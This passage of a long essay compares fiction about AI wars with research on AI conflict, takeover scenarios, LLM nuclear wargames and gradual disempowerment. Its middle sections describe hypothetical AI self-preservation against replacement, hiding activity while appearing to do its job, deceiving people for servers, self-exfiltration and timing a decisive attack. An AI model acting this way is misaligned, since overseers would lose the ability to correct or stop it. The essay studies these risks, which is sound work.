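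To prevent war, Goldstein wants better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and perhaps a territory of their own, for which he suggests Antarctica. He also suggests giving them a part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never go to war with each other. Zero One already has a territory, and it asks to join the main political body of its world. A screenwriter chose to start a war anyway, which isn't evidence against Goldstein, but under his own model those two measures might still fail. Nothing in the film limits the machines' growth. In the two-period example, people would have no reason to attack if a limit kept the AI's later chance of winning below 0.7.

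### Could legal rights keep the peace?

The rule that condemned B1-66ER is close to present law, under which an AI system is property and its owner may delete it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this rule could help to start a war. If a company's AI shares 40% of its goals, the company has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, if it can get one. An AI that foresees this has reason to act first, and since police and governments would side with the company, it also has reason to disable them. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complained that writers on AI risk concentrate on machines that carry out their orders in unforeseen ways and neglect the machine that attacks people because it has come to see them as a threat to its existence.

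Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. To attack means to try to put the other side out of action for good. They use these payoffs:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side, whatever the other does. It brings 1,000 instead of 0 against an attacker, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

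The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, which Salib and Goldstein assume rather than measure. They acknowledge that the situation might instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as the other keeps it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest case to solve. That makes their model a good way to test a remedy, but weak evidence that war is likely.

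Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help in this game, because an AI that expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted, which might have saved B1-66ER, helps a little. The company can still make the AI work, but has to treat it less badly. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, obeying is now worth 1,500 to the AI, more than the 1,000 it gets from a fight, and people get 3,500 from exploiting it. Neither side wants to change course, so the exploitation continues without a war.

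This peace breaks down if the numbers change slightly. To get it, people give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get from a successful attack. If that attack were worth only 3,999, giving the AI the more than 1,000 it needs to obey would leave people with less than the 3,000 they can get by ignoring it. People also cannot convincingly promise to keep respecting the right as AI becomes more capable.

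Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. The contracts they have in mind are for ordinary trade, not for keeping the peace, since nobody would be left to sue after a peace contract was breached. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Each trade leaves both sides better off, and a war would end all future trade.

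In the two-period example, the prospect of losing trade makes war less attractive to both sides. Suppose trade is worth an extra 0.05 to each side in every peaceful period, and war destroys it. In the second period the AI will now accept 0.70 of the unit, because trade makes up the difference. People can therefore get up to 1.05 in the first period and 0.35 in the second, for a total of 1.40, which is more than the 1.35 they expect from attacking.

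*The Second Renaissance* suggests an objection, because its two sides quarrel over trade. Zero One sells to everyone, and human economies shrink. Salib and Goldstein answer a similar worry with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI became better than people at every job, it might do best to concentrate on the most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. This is a reason to expect people to have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that they would earn enough to live on.

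Rights could also make the AI stronger, because an AI that can own property can buy more computers or factories. If trade raises its later chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.9, people can get at most 1.30 from peace, so they attack after all. Salib and Goldstein answer that they expect rights to do more good than harm in cases where rights make any difference. They add that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines. That works as long as somebody can collect the fines, which becomes doubtful if the AI's power grows faster than its stake in trade.

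### What the models leave out

Both papers exclude an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to overcome all opposition. If an AI is certain to win but would lose the equivalent of 5% of what there is to divide by fighting, people can bargain for at most that 5%, and for nothing if the AI would lose nothing. Goldstein compares such an AI to a person stepping on an ant-hill, who has nothing to negotiate with the ants. Salib and Goldstein think some AIs far more capable than people might still gain from trading with people.

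The theory therefore applies to a middle period, when an AI is strong enough to have a chance of winning but weak enough to fear losing. Salib and Goldstein expect such systems to be the most common kind in the short and medium term. If AI improves quickly, though, the commitment problem would be at its most severe, because a deal made during this period would soon have to bind an AI that no longer needed it.

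A big difference in strength can also prevent a war, if the weaker side recognises it. In *Colossus*, both governments submit because they can see the harm that resistance would bring. They get very bad terms, but the result is closer to a settlement than anything in the five main works.

In the two-period example, the AI gains by waiting and people strike first. This matches *The Second Renaissance* and *Sea of Rust*, where governments try to destroy or shut down all robots. In *R.U.R.* and *Reign of Steel*, the machines begin the war. Goldstein also allows for this, because a rising power may attack first if it guesses that its rival is about to attack.

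Another weakness is that all these models have only two players. Fearon acknowledges that his theory treats each state as a single actor. But in *The Second Renaissance*, some people march with the robots and follow them into the desert, and Ellison's three superpowers were fighting each other before AM turned on them. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to rival states and finds a significant risk that one would attack another to stop it from developing superintelligent AI first.

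Even the company in Salib and Goldstein's account represents humanity poorly, because it alone profits from replacing its AI while everyone shares the danger. It resembles leaders who gain from wars in which others suffer the harm, a case Fearon leaves aside. Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists of war usually treat complex groups as single actors, and that law coordinates what millions of people do.

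They argue more convincingly that the AI side can be counted as one decision-maker, if many copies of one AI share the same goals and can coordinate. Goldstein adds that AI systems wouldn't need a government to go to war, since loosely organised groups could fight a guerrilla campaign or a civil war. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence for this, since they organised themselves, although many others on the message board did not join in. Goldstein suggests making use of such divisions by building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it hard to act together. But it would also be hard to make peace with them, since none could make a promise on behalf of the others.

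## How does the machine win, and could a real one?

In fiction, the machine usually wins with things people gave it, such as missiles, factories or the job of handling an emergency. Writers who think a real AI could defeat humanity imagine it starting with less, often as just a program on a company's computers, so they have to explain how it would get the means to win.

### What people give the machine in fiction

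Skynet and AM have the shortest route to victory because their makers have already put them in charge of weapons. But some people survive Skynet's nuclear war, and in *The Terminator*, patrol machines from automated factories hunt them. Somebody must have built factories that could run without workers and survive a nuclear war, but the film doesn't explain who.

Colossus wins mostly by threatening to launch missiles. In the film, its designers seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply to prevent enemy interference, but this also keeps the designers out. Colossus detects its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a direct line to it. When the two governments cut the line, Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The governments quickly reconnect the machines. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the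 other hits the oil complex. Later, officials secretly begin to disable the missiles during routine servicing. Colossus notices and detonates two of them in their silos.

A threat like this works if people believe it and expect to be safe if they obey. Colossus can therefore rule the world after killing thousands of people instead of billions. It also needs people alive to service its missiles and to build the bigger computer it orders.

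The machines of *The Second Renaissance* start with no missiles, but they have land, freedom to trade and years to build factories. A factory can replace a destroyed robot much faster than a country can raise and train a soldier, and in a long war replacement speed matters more than who wins the first battle. Suppose both armies lose 10% of their strength every month. If the machines can replace 12% and the humans only 5%, then after fourteen months the machines' army has grown by about a third and the human army has shrunk by about half.

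In *Reign of Steel*, Overmind has no weapons or territory, but it has a biotechnology firm's computers and can break into others. After the AIs secretly release their diseases, they tell their owners they could find more cures with more resources, then use those resources to develop worse diseases. Workers and soldiers become scarce, so people build automated factories and weapons to replace them. A small nuclear war in October 2032 kills six million people directly, far fewer than the diseases do. By the time the AIs attack openly in 2034, people have built much of the army that the AIs use against them.

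### Could an AI win if it started with almost nothing?

The robots in *R.U.R.* win partly because there are so many of them. Holden Karnofsky, who has spent years directing charitable money towards reducing AI risk, thinks numbers might be enough for a real AI to win. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he compares the danger to the Terminator films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". He asks what would happen if a large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person working at a computer, cooperated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would attack.

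Karnofsky's estimate of the number of AI copies relies on training an advanced AI taking far more computing power than running it, so a company that has finished training one can use the same computers to run many copies. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ per year, the computers could run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky also gets several hundred million, using a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

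People could still unplug the computers, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them. They might also hide their activity on a company's own machines while appearing to do their jobs. Until they were strong enough to win, they would mostly behave well so that people would build more of them and give them more to do. He compares this to people who hate their government but don't revolt until they see a chance to win together.

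The agents that broke into Hugging Face did some of this on a small scale, though they weren't trying to overthrow anyone. Karnofsky argues that competing AI systems would not protect people if the systems preferred to cooperate with each other. This is true, but much depends on whether they would, which the argument leaves open. Colossus and Guardian take each other's side almost immediately, but real systems from rival companies might instead report each other.

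Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI to win by being far more intelligent than people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to an ordinary person playing chess against the best computer program. The person can't predict the program's moves but can be sure of losing. For the same reason, they say, nobody should expect to know in advance how a superintelligent AI would win.

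They do give an example, though not as a prediction. An AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of the company that made it, and later releases an engineered disease. To develop treatments and replace the workers who have died, people give AI systems more computing power and more robots. *Reign of Steel*, which Pulver published 28 years earlier, has much the same plot.

The chess comparison works best if both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster would usually beat the best program if the program started without its queen, and an AI without factories, laboratories or legal property also starts with a large handicap. Intelligence might help it overcome this, but experiments take time and factories need materials. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get so far ahead of people in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people are already removing the handicap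 by building robots and automated laboratories, because these are useful.

The AI gets its army this way in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are racing to build more capable AI, and both end up with systems that secretly have their own aims. The systems negotiate a peace treaty between the two countries and, as part of the deal, design a common successor that is supposed to enforce the treaty but really serves the AIs. Both governments welcome it, and special economic zones fill with robots and factories.

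In 2030, when people are mainly an obstacle to further expansion, the AI kills most of them within hours with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. There is hardly a war, because by then neither government has armed forces that could fight without the AI. In the other ending, the leading American company slows down, replaces its AI with a safer one and keeps control. The scenario describes in detail how a takeover might happen, but it depends on many steps, and a reader who doubts one of them has reason to think the whole less likely.

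### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. RAND, the American research organisation known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, chose a harder test in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

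The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave enough people alive to rebuild the population. A pandemic could come closer to causing extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995% of them. Vermeer writes that engineered diseases could probably be deadly enough, but that an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

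The report itself is more cautious. As quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. The team was most definite about a deliberate attempt to overheat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. They called this "a true extinction threat" that may disprove their hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would contribute.

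Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in any of the scenarios: extinction as its objective, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without people to maintain it. His team thinks an AI that lacked any of these would fail, although somebody might build one that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. Skynet has most of them, but Colossus lacks the first because it does not want to kill everyone.

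Physical systems may become easier for an AI to take over. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Something like this happens in the film *I, Robot* (2004), where a central computer takes over a new line of household robots through their network connection. RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

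Yudkowsky and Soares would object to the first item on Vermeer's list. They argue that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of covering the planet with factories and power plants, much as people have wiped out species while clearing land for farms. RAND's team did not find a scenario in which people went extinct without somebody intending it, but they looked at dangers that scientists already understand and could not test a technology that nobody has invented yet. The objection is therefore reasonable but very hard to check.

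Extinction is also much harder to achieve than takeover. The machines in *Reign of Steel* fail RAND's test because they leave millions of people alive, but they can do what they like with nearly all of them. A comment under Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people have lost control, they will probably never get it back, so an AI would have no reason to hurry and could kill the remaining population by quite simple means. The difficulty RAND sees in killing isolated survivors matters most if the AI has to finish before anyone can fight back.

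### What language models do in simulated crises

RAND's report considers three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. An AI might deceive the people who decide whether to use them, it might break into poorly protected systems, or a government might deliberately give it a role in that decision, as in the stories of Skynet, AM and Colossus. Researchers have tried to find out how language models would behave if given such a role.

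In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight imaginary countries interact for fourteen simulated days, with copies of one language model deciding for every country. Each day, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions had real consequences and did not mention that it was a simulation. They tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

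No model showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate over the two weeks, and all of them tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear actions about 0.2% of the time. A version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm did so 7% of the time, and once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it."

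These models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones in a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their own and then secretly chose what they would actually do. They had thirty options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that an accident would replace a player's choice with something more violent, and only that player would know it was an accident.

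The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear alerts and threats, a level that doesn't require firing a weapon. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated the action it had chosen. In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had ordered a nuclear campaign that it called "strictly limited to military targets".

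No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side back down only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 would have looked much safer than it was if it had been tested only in scenarios without a deadline. In those, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%.

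The design of the game probably explains some of this violence. Payne told one of the two leaders to be a risk-taker, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. No humans played for comparison, but Payne cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

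The results may also depend on wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes research in which models made different decisions when researchers reworded a crisis or ran the same one again. It also reports Touchent's finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English.

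These experiments therefore give governments good reason not to assume that a language model will be cautious with nuclear weapons, but they are poor evidence of how often a model would use them in a real crisis. They also don't show AI turning on humanity, because every model was playing for one country against another, as in the world war in Ellison's story before AM wakes up.

### Who is allowed to launch

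Governments could block Skynet's route by keeping AI out of the launch decision, and some have promised to do so. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep this control when they met in Lima in November 2024. An American defence law from the following month says AI must not undermine the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

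None of these is a treaty, and Russia did not join either statement. Soviet engineers built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, although most accounts say officers still had to take part. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it.

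Governments may also be tempted to automate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that a nuclear threat can be more believable if an automated system backs it, because people then have less power to call it off. Colossus's makers seal it inside a mountain for a similar reason.

A government that keeps its promise may still get little protection from it. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders could come to rely on an AI's advice and carry it out with little thought, which would in practice leave the AI in charge. A leader can also decide based on false information. In the film *WarGames* (1983), the computer has no permission to launch anything at first, but it runs a simulation that appears on the military's screens as a Soviet attack, and the generals nearly retaliate. A promise about missiles would also not stop Overmind or the AI in *AI 2027*, which win with diseases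 and factories.

### Why the stories have a long war

An AI that could choose when to attack would usually do better to wait. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning now and would have a 95% chance in three years if people didn't discover its plans and stop it first. If the chance of being stopped is 20%, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, chance of winning. Attacking now would be better only if the chance of being stopped were above about 68%. This is why Karnofsky and *AI 2027* expect a quiet period followed by a short, decisive attack. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an AI would avoid a fight it might lose.

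Skynet has to attack immediately because its operators are already trying to shut it down, and it eventually loses the long war that follows. A real AI might also attack early if its developers were about to replace it, or if it overestimated its strength. Better monitoring could provoke such an attack by making discovery more likely, but people would have a much better chance of winning than if the AI had been free to wait.

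A long war suits writers because a story needs characters who can still affect what happens, and an attack that succeeds in one afternoon leaves none. Čapek's robots spare Alquist, Ted is left alive by AM to narrate, and *Reign of Steel* needs millions of survivors so that its players have characters to play. Cargill can kill off all the humans because his narrator is a robot. *AI 2027* instead puts nearly all of its story before the attack, in the meetings where people decide how much to trust the AI, and covers the killing in a few sentences.

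## What happens when people depend on the machine's infrastructure?

An off switch protects people only while they can live without the machine. Skynet and Colossus fight back when their operators try to regain control. In some other stories, people could freely turn the machines off but leave them on because they depend on them for food, heat and air. Researchers similarly argue that stopping an AI system would do more harm as more of society comes to run on it.

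### From Butler to *The Matrix Reloaded*

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, first wrote about machines taking over in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch dated 13 June 1863. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals and plants. He expects people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and to probably live well, because the machines will need them to do repairs and build new machines. He calls for the immediate destruction of every machine and writes that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

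The letter is at least half a joke, but the idea that people are slaves to whatever they can't destroy is worth taking seriously, partly because it doesn't require any machine to have a mind. Still, it goes too far, because people may be able to correct a system that they can't shut down without serious harm. Most people would die if farming stopped, yet nobody considers them slaves to wheat, because farmers can breed a different variety or plant something else.

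Butler took the idea further in the machine chapters of *Erewhon*. A professor argues that if people lost every machine, down to their knives and clothes, and the knowledge of how to make more, they would be extinct in six weeks. The Erewhonians destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years while they still can. They choose that cutoff after a long quarrel over whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen use. No machine resists, but a civil war between the supporters and opponents of machinery is said to have halved the population.

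In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) imagines people who, unlike those in *Erewhon*, can't live without modern machines. They live underground, each alone in a small room, where the Machine brings food, music and medicine at the press of a button. Vashti, one of them, gives lectures from her armchair to an audience she never meets. Each engineer knows one part of the Machine, and nobody alive understands the whole. The authorities eventually abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds.

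Then small things go wrong. The music has strange noises in it, the bathwater smells, and beds fail to appear when people call for them. People complain to a committee and then get used to each fault. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, turns out to need mending itself. One day the communication system fails all over the world without warning. Vashti is lecturing at the time, and assumes a friend who doesn't answer is asleep. Soon the rest of the Machine stops, and she dies with everyone around her, although her son Kuno has told her that some people still live on the surface. In Forster's story, people lose control of their lives without any machine gaining it, since the Machine has no wish to rule and never attacks anyone.

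In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Councillor Hamann, one of the leaders of Zion, takes Neo down at night to see the machinery that keeps the underground city alive. Neo says that people control these machines and could shut them down if they wanted to. Hamann cheerfully agrees that this must be what control is, then adds that they would have to think about what would happen to their lights, heat and air. He admits that he has no idea how the water recycling works. Neo is right that nothing would stop people from shutting the machines down, but threatening to do so isn't much use when they need the machines to survive.

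In Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), by contrast, people who depend on machines end up depending on whoever controls them. A member of a powerful sisterhood tells the young hero that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people, who had the machines, enslave them. The revolt that followed, the Butlerian Jihad, lasted 93 years and left a commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind, according to the novel's glossary, which Sci Phi Journal quotes. The magazine traces the revolt's name to Samuel Butler. Prequels that Herbert's son co-wrote decades later turned the revolt into a war against machine rulers, which is closer to the pattern of the five main works but drops the original's point about who owns the machines.

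### How stopping becomes too expensive

As people come to depend on an AI system, shutting it down can become harder to justify even if the danger stays the same. Suppose that leaving the system on carries a 10% chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. Switching it off removes that danger but does 2 units of harm early on, when few people use the system, and 30 units later, when hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. Shutdown is therefore worth it early on but not later. To justify a shutdown, the chance of disaster would have to be above 2% early on and above 30% later.

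People might prefer to wait and see whether the system is dangerous. If they were certain to get a clear warning in time, waiting would mean a 10% chance of losing 30, an expected loss of 3, which is only slightly worse than losing 2 now. But if the warning came in only half of the dangerous cases, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.5.

The loss of 2 from stopping early is the most doubtful number here. It has to include everything people would have gained from the system in later years, which could be a great deal if the system is very useful. If this loss were 12, leaving the system on would be the better choice from the start, even without a warning. The example therefore supports stopping a dangerous system early only if its benefits are modest or people can get them some other way.

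An early shutdown may not be worthwhile for any one participant, even when it would benefit all of them together. Suppose ten companies each run a tenth of the system and share equally in any harm it causes. A company that stops loses 0.2 and removes a tenth of the danger, which is worth 1 to the group but only 0.1 to the company. So all ten keep running their parts.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how the cost might climb from 2 to 30. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper mainly covers how rival states could deter each other from reckless AI projects, but it also describes how people could lose control without any dramatic event. Each task that people hand over to AI makes it more natural to hand over the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt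 and Wang call the result irreversible entanglement. AI becomes so much a part of essential services that switching it off is more and more disruptive, and people cede authority to the systems that run those services.

People who depend on a machine's infrastructure can lose control even if the machine doesn't resist shutdown, though resistance would make the problem worse. Skynet's funders, for example, gave away their authority before it became self-aware.

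### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI ever seeks power. In the paper's view, these institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. The paper argues that this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

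Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A person can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer has earned some too. If AI does the work instead, wages stop being the main way money reaches people, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

Competition pushes firms to depend on AI, since human checks slow them down. A company can copy an AI as soon as it has the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions for people and follow safety rules, but few such obligations apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that expectations speed up the change. Students have less reason to train for a job they think AI will soon do, and employers have more reason to use AI when fewer people are trained.

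People might stay rich as this happens, since they could own shares or receive payments from the state, but they would have less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence. Butler also expected people to become livestock, but he thought the machines would have to treat them kindly because the machines needed their help. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about what happens when machines no longer need that help.

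In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as things that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers would usually disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems also write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread without doing people any good. The researchers give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became part of the text that developers use to train later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. The researchers say this did little harm.

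They also expect people to turn to AI companions because human patience and affection are scarce. As more of social life passes through AI, a person would lose more by staying out of it. Vashti, who knows her friends only through the Machine, is an early fictional example.

States need citizens to pay taxes, administer the government and enforce its orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that mistreats its people too badly risks a revolt that its own troops won't put down. If AI systems generate most of the taxable income and do most of the policing, rulers lose these reasons to listen to citizens. *R.U.R.* illustrates this bluntly when robot infantry fires on a crowd in Madrid.

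Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. These states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to depend less on their citizens' consent. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government can do without much of its citizens' labour and still answer to them. Even an oil state needs human officials and soldiers, though, and a fully automated state might not.

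Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions could be relied on to correct one another. For example, if voters taxed AI profits and shared out the money, people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so solving an economic problem would create a political one. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

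Unlike in AM's story, every system here could be doing exactly what its user asked, and there would be nobody to fight. *Dune* is closer, but there people lose their freedom to other people. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in the hands of a few people, but add that much of the power might end up with no human at all.

How far the process would go depends on how much people can still do better than machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people stayed better than AI at a large part of the work, companies and governments would still need them, and the process could stop halfway. Rising wages wouldn't show that it would stop, though. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse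 before it has taken over the last.

### Cutting off the machines' power

Machines also depend on things that people might take away. In the second part of *The Second Renaissance*, human leaders who are losing the war try to cut off the machines' solar power. Their aircraft spread a black cloud across the sky, and their armies attack underneath it. The plan fails because the machines start drawing energy from the bodies of captured people. (This wouldn't work in reality, since a body gives off no more energy than its food contains.) The humans, who have no substitute for the sun, ruin their own world, and generations later the free survivors live deep underground with the machinery that Hamann shows Neo.

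RAND has studied real options with some of the same drawbacks. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) imagines an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He examines three ways the United States might respond alone, at short notice and with global effect.

| Option | What it might achieve | Cost to society | Main doubt |
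|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | Damage the electronics the AI runs on | Damage to power and other critical infrastructure, and a risk of nuclear war | Shielding and the toughness of modern systems make the effect very uncertain |
| A global internet shutdown | Make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate | Severe disruption of essential services | The internet has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete |
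| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing resources or hunt it down | Attack the AI with less damage to everything else | New risks if people lose control of the tools too | The tools are speculative and may not work against a sophisticated AI |

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a situation in the first place is therefore of the highest importance. He also says that a pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and go on fighting. The leaders who darken the sky fail this test. (He mentions in his acknowledgements that he used a language model to draft the first version of the paper's summary.)

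These doubts make a late shutdown look even worse in the worked example, which assumed that switching the system off always works. If it works only half the time, people lose 30 and still face half of the danger. The chance of disaster would then have to be above 60%, instead of 30%, for a shutdown to be worth trying.

But the study covers only the most extreme stage of the problem. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. OpenAI could have used a local measure during the Hugging Face attack by stopping the test. So although the study gives good reason not to count on a worldwide off switch later, it gives no reason to think that people couldn't stop a dangerous AI today.

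### How dependent are people now?

Recent failures of ordinary computer systems give some idea of the effects. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of companies' websites and apps for much of a day. Some owners of internet-connected mattresses couldn't adjust them. Amazon explained that two automated processes had interfered with each other and left an important address record empty. The automation couldn't repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand. In November, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and the social network X unavailable to many users for several hours.

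Both failures show that many services can depend on the same hidden part, and that their users may learn this only when it breaks, though neither failure had much to do with advanced AI. Unlike in Forster's story, there were still engineers who understood the systems well enough to repair them. The same was true of a much more serious failure in April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity within seconds and operators restored most of it by the next morning.

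Dependence on AI itself is harder to measure. In November 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 88% of the organisations in its survey regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only about a third had begun to scale it up across the company. A company that uses AI also may not need it. If its staff could do the same work without AI tomorrow, a shutdown would make the company lose some time and money but little else. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more revealing measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised. It would also help to know how long each essential service could run without AI.

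People could limit the harm from a shutdown by having substitutes. If several companies sell similar systems, a hospital that finds a fault in one can move to another. This helps least when the competing systems share a data centre, a supplier or a flaw. A hospital would find it harder to give up AI altogether, because it would have to compete with others that still used it.

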